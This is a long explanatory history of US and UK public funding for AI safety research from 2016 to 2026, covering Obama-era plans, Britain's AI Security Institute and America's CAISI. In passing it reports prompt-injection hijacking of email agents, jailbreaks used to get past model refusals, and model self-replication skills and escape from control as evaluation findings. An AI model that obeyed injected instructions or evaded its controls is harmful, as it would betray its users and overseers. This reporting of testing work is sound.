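The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the policy report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare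 was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

This reasoning holds if methods developed for today's systems also work on much stronger ones, as AAAI's comment implied. If Critch was right, some of the necessary research would look pointless until it was urgently needed, and a government that followed the council's advice would fund too little of it. The advice also assumed plenty of warning, but the council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. It also noted that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made companies more secretive.

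A task force led by Matheny and Lynne Parker of the NSF wrote the companion volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). One of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. This strategy covered explaining a model's decisions, checking that systems meet their specifications, resisting attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Under the last of these, the task force considered software that rewrites itself to become more capable. It called for research on ways to confine such a system during testing, check that it keeps its designers' original goals, and give it values it cannot alter. This was much closer to what MIRI and Bostrom's institute had asked for than any of the policy report's recommendations.

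The table lists the recommendations from both volumes that bear most directly on safety research.

| Recommendation | Who was to act | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior officials | The council's AI subcommittee | Policy report |
| Tell the government when milestones are likely | Industry | Policy report |
| Give priority to basic and long-term AI research | Federal government | Policy report |
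| Work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering | AI and safety professionals and their societies | Policy report |
| Write a framework for coordinating AI research, including research on safety | Federal research agencies | Research plan |
| Study the supply of AI researchers | The federal programme that coordinates computing research | Research plan |

AAAI had asked the government to help create a discipline of AI safety engineering and to fund research in it. The council recommended developing the discipline, but its recommendation left out the funding and was addressed to the profession rather than to any agency.

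Neither report set aside money for safety. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016, somewhat more than Obama had guessed, but the council did not report how much of this went to safety. One percent of the 2016 figure would have been $12 million, which is more than the $10 million Musk donated for AI safety research in January 2015 and about twice the $5.6 million Coefficient Giving awarded in August 2016 to found an alignment centre at Berkeley.

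The council made an economic case for spending more on AI as a whole. It cited studies suggesting that the country spent between a quarter and half as much on research as would be best for growth, and research agencies told it that AI researchers could make good use of a significant increase in funding. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The research plan made a similar case for neglected topics, on the assumption that companies would underinvest in areas that resembled public goods. The task force wrote that safety needed more investment, but it left each agency to act within its existing mission and budget.

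### How people read the statements

MIRI called the policy report "very promising". Its November newsletter described the interview and the report as a major development, because a president and his staff were discussing an intelligence explosion, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and open problems in AI safety. A few years earlier, these subjects were seldom discussed outside a small group of researchers and philosophers. MIRI also had reason to be pleased because the council cited a paper on AI forecasting that MIRI had helped to produce. MIRI's post quoted in full the council's statement that these concerns should not be the main driver of policy, and did not discuss how much funding might follow.

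Robohub observed in *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that the executive branch had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Corinne Cath, Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who work on the ethics of technology, compared the policy report with British and European Parliament reports from the same period. They found that all three covered many ethical and economic issues adequately but lacked a long-term strategy. The research plan, which had the most to offer on safety, got less press coverage than the policy report, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents computing researchers.

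These readings are compatible. Officials had learned a good deal about AI risk by October 2016, and the research plan shows that some of them understood the technical problems in detail. The government committed to coordination and monitoring.

### From 2017 to 2022

It was hard for Obama to do more because he had sent Congress his last full budget request in February 2016, before the workshops began, and Congress kept agencies on stopgap funding until May 2017. His administration's remaining contribution was a December report about jobs, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

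Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and left OSTP without a director for nearly two years. Work on the plan continued at a lower level. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Michael Garris of NIST, lists a State Department official as the AI subcommittee's new co-chair alongside Garris. The slides list carrying out the research plan among the subcommittee's tasks and safety among its focus areas, but the task was to coordinate. In 2018 the government formed the interagency working group on AI research that the plan had suggested, and it asked the public how to update the plan. AAAI (2018) was among those that replied.

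In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to give AI research priority within their budgets but provided no new money. That June, NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, published the updated plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The new administration shifted the emphasis towards competition with other countries, but the plan kept its strategy for research on safety and security and added one on partnerships with companies.

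Some safety research received federal money in these years. DARPA invited proposals for AI systems that can explain their decisions in August 2016, two months before the White House published its reports, and later funded work on defending models against deceptive inputs. IARPA began a programme in 2019 to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This was all interpretability and robustness research, which the agencies wanted for military and intelligence purposes. The NSF did not open a grant programme devoted to the safety of machine-learning systems until 2023.

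The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons. It authorised about $4.8 billion for AI research at the NSF over five years and about $390 million for NIST, and it required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act did not appropriate this money, and Congress reserved no share of it for safety. NIST published drafts of the framework in 2022. In October of that year, under President Joe Biden, OSTP issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed "safe and effective systems" as its first principle but provided no funding.

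Civilian agencies spent about $1.7 billion on AI research of all kinds in fiscal 2022, roughly three times as much as in 2018, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2023. Part of the increase may come from agencies labelling more of their work as AI. The totals are not directly comparable with the $1.1 billion for 2015, which included unclassified defence research, and they do not show how much went to safety research.

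### Did the interview lead to spending?

OSTP had announced its workshops, held the one on safety and commissioned the research plan before Obama sat down with Ito, and DARPA's programme on explanation was also under way. The interview therefore publicised this work but did not start it. Obama clearly followed the subject and may have encouraged the work in private, but any such encouragement would have come from his interest in AI rather than from the interview.

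Obama gave a figure only for AI research in general, and he offered the $80 billion as a comparison with the moon programme, not as a request. There was no target for safety funding, so no agency could have missed one. Nor can anyone show that any new money for safety resulted. The programmes that began after 2016 came at least several months later, from agencies with their own motives. Congress and the Trump administration also had a separate reason to spend more after China announced in July 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

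The research plan outlasted Obama's presidency. Its safety strategy remained in the 2019 update and in another under Biden in 2023, partly because some of the same people stayed involved. Parker joined OSTP in 2018 and ran the office coordinating national AI policy under both Trump and Biden until 2022. Officials who wanted to fund safety research could cite the plan's recommendation, which gave them a modest advantage in budget negotiations. But for six years the plan had no budget of its own, and how much safety research the government funded depended on what individual agencies wanted for their own purposes.

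## The United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: from a prime minister's speech to a funded institute

On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI, and he announced a new AI Safety Institute (AISI). The first £100 million for safety research had come six months earlier, when ministers were thinking mainly about economic growth. The institute now has a planned budget of £60 million a year, and ministers have promised it £120 million more.

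### The first £100 million

In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind tools like ChatGPT. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million, on top of about £900 million already promised for computing. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak presented the money as a way to create better-paid jobs and improve healthcare. Officials planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but mainly so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it.

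The taskforce turned towards safety over the summer. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. A week later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said there was a duty to children and grandchildren to ensure AI develops safely. Ministers told Parliament that autumn that they had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

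The £100 million therefore became safety money gradually, and most of the change happened before the October speech.

### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and help criminals carry out cyberattacks and fraud. He called losing control of AI unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. But AI developers themselves were warning about such risks, and he thought leaders had a responsibility to act.

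He argued for public funding on the grounds that only the companies were testing their models for safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He did not want to rush into regulation, because he doubted that anyone could write good laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand.

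None of the sums Sunak named in his speech was new money for safety. He said the government had "already invested £100m" in the taskforce, but this was an overstatement, since the taskforce's research team was only a few months old and could hardly have spent it all. He gave no figure for AISI. He also announced a new £100 million, but it was for using AI to find treatments for diseases.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. On the second day, the taskforce became AISI.

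*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out three functions for the institute (AISI): testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing information. AISI was to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. It would not be a regulator or decide whether a company could release a model. The department kept the taskforce's other work, which was finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI industry.

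The same paper contained the first long-term promise of money. AISI would receive the equivalent of the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much. DSIT did not state the amount. The promise came a week after the speech, but ministers had planned the two together, so the speech is better seen as announcing the decision than as causing it.

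### The budget under three prime ministers

Sunak lost the July 2024 election, and the promise, which ran to 2030, did not bind the new Labour government led by Keir Starmer. Labour soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had never set aside the money. It kept AISI, and in June 2025 it revived the supercomputer.

| Date | Prime minister | Decision | Money for safety |
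|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sunak | Start-up fund for the taskforce | £100 million, shared with other aims |
| October 2023 | Sunak | Speech announcing AISI | No new sum |
| November 2023 | Sunak | AISI opens | The 2024–25 amount every year to 2030, if still needed |
| 2025–26 | Starmer | Annual budget | £66 million |
| June 2025 | Starmer | Spending Review for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million, or £60 million a year |
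| October 2026 | Burnham | Budget | £120 million more, over an unclear period |

The annual figures come from DSIT's research plans. They show a 9% cut, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, then a flat budget. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about a sixth less than the 2025–26 budget did. So before the October 2026 Budget, the government was planning for AISI's budget to shrink slowly in real terms while the models it tests grew more capable. The planned budget was still several times the American institute's opening budget.

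Ministers announced the £240 million more than once. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand AI in Britain. A later government announcement on overall research spending, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, included it again.

AISI has also moved closer to ministers. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and put AISI in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. When the Spending Review came out, the law firm Osborne Clarke had expected AISI to become an arm's-length body, with more distance between its researchers and ministers (Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*). A research unit in the new office can brief the prime minister quickly, but it is more exposed to a change of leader or priorities than an independent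 body would be.

### In-house research and outside grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI), as it is now called, probably spends most of its money on its own staff, computing and tests. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, and priority access to the government's research supercomputers. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service and helps explain how it has hired people from OpenAI and Google.

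Its three main grant programmes total £40.5 million over more than two years. That is less than one year of AISI's budget, and some of the grant money comes from other funders.

The oldest programme, worth £8.5 million, pays for research on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on whole sectors such as healthcare or energy. Donelan announced it in May 2024 (the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*), but Sunak's party lost power before the call opened. Applicants had until 26 November, and the first awards were due in February 2025 (Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*). The Challenge Fund followed in 2025 with £5 million, in grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The government wanted it to support research on protecting critical systems and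 on ways for people to monitor AI systems that act on their own.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the three and the closest to the core of AI safety research. AISI opened it in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, subject to checks on the applicant. Winners also get cloud computing credits and help from AISI's researchers.

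The call asked for ideas from fields that rarely work on AI safety, such as cryptography, cognitive science and complexity theory. Complexity theorists have long studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more, and people who oversee a highly capable model face a similar problem. One proposed solution is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, helped to develop in 2018. Two copies of a model argue about a question, and each can challenge any step in the other's reasoning. A judge who cannot check the whole argument may still be able to check the single step in dispute. Theorists try to prove when an honest debater would win, which is work that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

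AISI made the first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, a figure the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the following month (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). British taxpayers provide only part of it. The original partners included the Canadian safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI joined later, with OpenAI adding about £5.6 million. The partners' money is a small example of crowding in, unless they would have given it to other safety projects anyway.

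### Safeguarded AI

Britain's other large safety programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research. ARIA launched the £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director that August. The programme aimed to give a numerical guarantee that an AI system was safe before anyone used it, as engineers do for bridges.

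Dalrymple's plan works roughly as follows for an electricity grid:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They state the requirement in the same mathematical language, for example that the chance of a major blackout must stay below a certain level.
3. A powerful AI system, isolated from the real grid, designs a program to control it and writes a proof that the program meets the requirement.
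4. A much simpler program, which people can inspect, checks the proof. The operator installs the controller only if the proof is correct.

With this method, nobody has to trust the powerful AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The weak point is the first step, writing the mathematical model. A proof about a model of the grid guarantees nothing about the real grid if the model leaves out something important, and nobody knows how to write a reliable model of some risks, such as the ways a chatbot could manipulate its users. The method therefore suits power grids and other engineered systems better than general-purpose assistants.

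ARIA also awards money in an unusual way. One programme director sets a goal, divides it into technical areas, publishes a call for each and chooses the teams with advice from reviewers. This is faster than deciding by committee and allows for odd ideas, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement. The 2022 law that created ARIA largely keeps ministers out of the choice of projects, so Safeguarded AI is hard to credit to Sunak's speech. But ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, also advised Sunak on setting up the taskforce.

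The UK government says ARIA's total budget will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029–30. The increase covers all of ARIA's work, including robots for social care, so it does not show whether spending on AI safety will grow.

### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced what news reports described as about £600 million for AI. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) called the whole sum security funding. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added the individual items up to £621 million, of which £415 million was for security. The rest was for investment in British AI companies, chip design and similar projects.

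The table lists the security items, plus two that the chancellor, John Healey, included in the Budget on 28 October. The sums come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and, for the last two rows, from Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*.

| Item | Public money | Is it AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Mostly |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Mostly not: it uses AI to detect outbreaks and develop medicines |
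| Biological surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens | £65 million | No |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | No: it uses AI tools for cybersecurity |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | No, for the same reason |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Partly |
| Cybersecurity for hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million | No |

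Only the £120 million for AISI, about 19% of the £621 million, clearly counts as AI safety research, and some of that will pay for technical standards. The National Agentic Security Unit will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. This is close to safety researchers' work on control and monitoring, although much of it will be operational. If all of the unit's £40 million counted, the total would be £160 million, or at most 23% of the more than £700 million that Koopman reports for the full package.

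A looser definition would include vaccines and stronger computer networks, which protect people from someone who misuses AI. A government worried about AI has good reasons to fund both, but a vaccine works equally well whether or not AI helped to design the virus, and developing one teaches researchers nothing about how to make an AI system safe. The loosest definition would include all £479 million in the table, four times the strict figure.

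The AI Biosecurity Lab's headline figure overstates public funding the most. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million, but only a third of that is public money. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

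The lab can't use the credits to pay a biologist or buy a sequencing machine, and it can spend each company's credits only on that company's products. "Up to" means that the lab may receive less. The companies presumably value the credits at or near their normal prices, so the credits may cost them much less than the stated value. If a company spends 50p on computing for every £1 it charges, £100 million in credits costs it £50 million, and less if it has spare capacity. The credits could still be very useful to a lab that needs to run many AI agents. Nvidia's pledge of computing time is also a contribution in kind, so neither it nor the credits belong in a total of public spending.

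The lab will be an independent nonprofit and will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Its mission also includes risks from advances in AI. If it later studies which model abilities help someone make a pathogen, part of its budget will go to AI safety research.

The £120 million adds 50% to AISI's £240 million from the Spending Review. Its effect on AISI's annual budget depends on how many years it covers, which the Treasury did not specify. If spread evenly over the three years after 2026–27, it would raise that budget from £60 million to £100 million.

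### A second warning after the money

On 30 November 2026, a month after the Budget, Burnham warned a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He quoted a letter AISI had sent him the day before, which concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although AISI said it was highly uncertain (transcript published by Byrne, one of the MPs, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

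Burnham offered no new money for research. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) refers back to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. That figure roughly matches the £479 million of security items above, so it probably includes the biosecurity money. The new measures were mostly diplomatic and administrative. Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish proposals for international standards. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safety principles during Britain's presidency in 2027.

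Burnham was interested in AI before the Budget, and had said in September that it would be at the top of his G20 agenda. But there were other reasons to spend. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased the pressure on governments to act. AISI's work also influenced what Burnham said. A government that funds researchers to study a risk is more likely to hear about it, and their warnings can support the next request for money.

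### What the money has bought

AISI also produces tools that others can use. Its open-source software, Inspect, lets companies, universities and other governments run the same tests in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. Rivals and outsiders can share it at no extra cost, so it fits the economic argument for public funding well.

AISI also measures what models can do. For its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it tested how well people without expertise could write plans for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. They were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI checked this in a real laboratory, which few other evaluators do because it is slow and expensive. A fivefold increase from a very low starting point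 could still leave most novices unable to write a feasible plan. The *Trends Report* also found rapid improvement in the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers.

Other studies test safeguards. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute examined whether developers of biological AI models could make them safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering removed the dangerous abilities with little damage to useful ones, but users could sometimes restore the dangerous abilities by training the model further. A second study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a published biological tool from the limited information in its paper. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection than its owners might expect.

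AISI has also found flaws in models before their release. *The Economist* reported in February 2026 that AISI's testers had found several serious weaknesses that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before release. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes how such tests work. Four specialists asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax, and when it refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

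These discoveries are the clearest benefit of the funding, but nobody knows how much harm they prevented. The companies' own testers might have found the same flaws a week later, or an attacker might have found them first. Outsiders also hear mainly about the successes, because AISI and the companies rarely publish the details of a flaw that someone could still exploit.

### Voluntary access

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that several leading developers had not yet let AISI test their models before release, despite the promises at Bletchley. That November, AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of a new Anthropic model. By February 2026, AISI had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

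Members of both houses of Parliament have asked whether AISI should have legal powers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, so that a health regulator, for instance, would supervise AI in hospitals. This is a reasonable way to handle a faulty diagnosis, but no regulator of a single sector is well placed to find out whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a pathogen. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025) answered a similar question that October in *AI Security Institute*, emphasising AISI's commitment to rigorous research on the most serious risks.

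The better defence of voluntary access is that companies share more with people they trust. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI gets early access because developers respect it (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). A company legally forced to hand over a model could do the minimum, while one that cooperates may also explain how it built the model and which safeguards it worries about. But AISI can do little when a company refuses. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

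Burnham's principles do not yet change this. He wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies, but so far he has only asked the companies to cooperate. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, reminded him that Anthropic had just removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

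### The change of name

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics feared that AISI would neglect other harms. They had some basis for this, because the founding paper of 2023 had listed effects on society, including biased decisions and damage to democracy, among its four priorities for testing, and the government now said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

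The critics were right about bias, but alignment research grew after the renaming. Ten days after the new name was announced, ministers told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The Alignment Project opened five months later. In March 2026 Narayan said that AISI was studying both the abilities a model would need to evade human control and the tendency of models to misbehave.

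AISI still studied some of AI's effects on society. In December 2025 its researchers reported in *Science* that training could make chatbots up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, and that the more persuasive models were also less accurate. The same month, AISI found that nearly one in ten British people used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. The institute's research changed less than its name did, though it would not have funded a study of biased hiring software.

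### Dependence on the companies

AISI depends on AI companies for access to models and for many of its experienced staff. Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund the Alignment Project and are due to supply credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab. On the day it renamed AISI, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. In DSIT (2025), the press release for both announcements, Anthropic promised to keep working closely with AISI.

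None of this shows that AISI has softened a result. It publishes findings that are awkward for the industry, and its letter to Burnham was unflattering about the companies' safety methods. But that letter was about the field as a whole. Criticising a particular company shortly before a product release would be a harder test of AISI's independence, and outsiders can't easily tell how often AISI has avoided doing so.

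The government could depend less on the companies without losing their help by paying the normal price for model access and letting reviewers with no ties to the donors choose the Alignment Project grants. A legal right to test models would reduce its dependence further.

### How far the speech explains the funding

Sunak's speech came six months after the first £100 million, so it cannot have caused that funding, and it came too late to explain the taskforce's move towards safety. His interest in the subject probably did matter, though. The taskforce reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, he chose a chair who worried about extreme risks, and he decided to host the summit. Other events also encouraged the government to act. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", and the warnings from scientists and company leaders in the spring of 2023 would have reached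 any prime minister.

It is hard to judge whether Starmer's government kept Sunak's promise, because neither the speech nor the founding paper included a funding figure for AISI. AISI got funding for every year to 2029–30, but the £60 million a year may be more or less than Sunak's government intended.

The original £100 million was new money, although not all of it was for safety at first. The £240 million mostly continued an existing programme at a slightly lower level. The clearest increase is the £120 million of October 2026, which came under a prime minister from a different party, three years after Sunak's speech.

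The programme's survival is the strongest evidence that Sunak achieved something lasting. AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, one change of governing party, a change of name and the abolition of its department. Burnham, a political opponent, credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset". By 2026 it had staff, tools and agreements with companies that a new government would have struggled to replace, and ministers used its advice. The speech helped to turn a temporary taskforce into a permanent institution that later governments could fund. The £120 million has not yet appeared in AISI's annual budgets, so it is too early to say whether that funding will last.

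## The United States, 2023 to 2026: the federal AI testing centre

The US government's main civilian body for testing advanced AI models opened as the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and has since changed its name twice. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump described the dangers of AI very differently, but Congress has not set aside more than $10 million a year for the institute under either of them.

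### Biden's order and the US AI Safety Institute

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech in London. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. That threshold was several times the computing that outsiders thought had gone into GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. For this requirement, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. He also told the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for testing models.

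Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened. Neither the order nor the announcement provided money, so NIST had to start the institute with existing funds. NIST's total budget then fell by about a tenth in fiscal 2024.

In March 2024, Congress set aside $10 million of that smaller total for the institute. Days later, the administration asked for nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute, in fiscal 2025. Congress never passed a regular budget for 2025, and a stopgap law kept NIST's funding close to its 2024 level for the whole year.

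The institute still recruited some well-known people. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety that April. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), one of the institute's studies, shows that a small team of government testers can find weaknesses that a standard test misses. An AI agent that reads a user's email may come across a message with hidden instructions and obey them as if they came from the user. The institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a public set of simulated tasks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes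 then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

No law specifically established the institute, which operated under NIST's general research powers, so a commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose without Congress's approval. Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills in 2024 to establish it permanently, but neither passed.

### Vance in Paris and the change to CAISI

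Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement but left the institute in place. Kelly resigned early in February, and Reuters reported that nobody from the institute would join the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, people should check whether the rules would protect the public or the companies, but said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". He announced no funding for safety research and no explicit cut to it.

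Its effect on staff is harder to measure. Later that month NIST prepared to dismiss probationary employees, a serious threat to an institute where most people were new. The eventual cuts at NIST were much smaller than the first reports suggested, but a researcher with an offer from an AI company still had a good reason to take it.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Its new jobs included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing regulation abroad that the administration considered burdensome. Lutnick's announcement provided no new money. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more testing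 work and also made recommendations on research.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) was an early result of the new mission. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is useful safety evidence for anyone choosing a model, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. The findings would be more persuasive if CAISI published equally detailed criticism of American models.

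In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous, and he proposed an AI system to help enforce the international ban on biological weapons. He gave no budget for it, and such a system would be a use of AI, not AI safety research.

### Early access to models

CAISI reached new testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026. These agreements can give government scientists access to models, but they can't provide federal money for the scientists' salaries. Unless Congress raises the centre's budget, each additional developer reduces the staff time available for each model.

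On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

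The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process.

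The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and they must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more about hacking than NIST does and can handle secret material. But researchers elsewhere can't build on classified tests, and the order's tests cover only cyberattacks, leaving out biological weapons and the possibility that a model might escape its developer's control.

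The order's only provision on research funding gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any grant programmes had money available for people developing AI tools that detect software flaws. Any money found would not be new, and it would pay mainly for cybersecurity.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration produced the framework that month but did not publish it, and the June order provided no funds for carrying it out. The agencies therefore had to rely on their existing budgets unless Congress gave them more.

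Lawyers at the firm Skadden thought a voluntary system could still put pressure on companies, because developers who stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). They also saw some continuity with Biden, who persuaded leading developers in 2023 to promise safety tests before release. In their view, Britain's institute gives the government a more established role in testing than the American framework does.

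### The September order and the companies' accord

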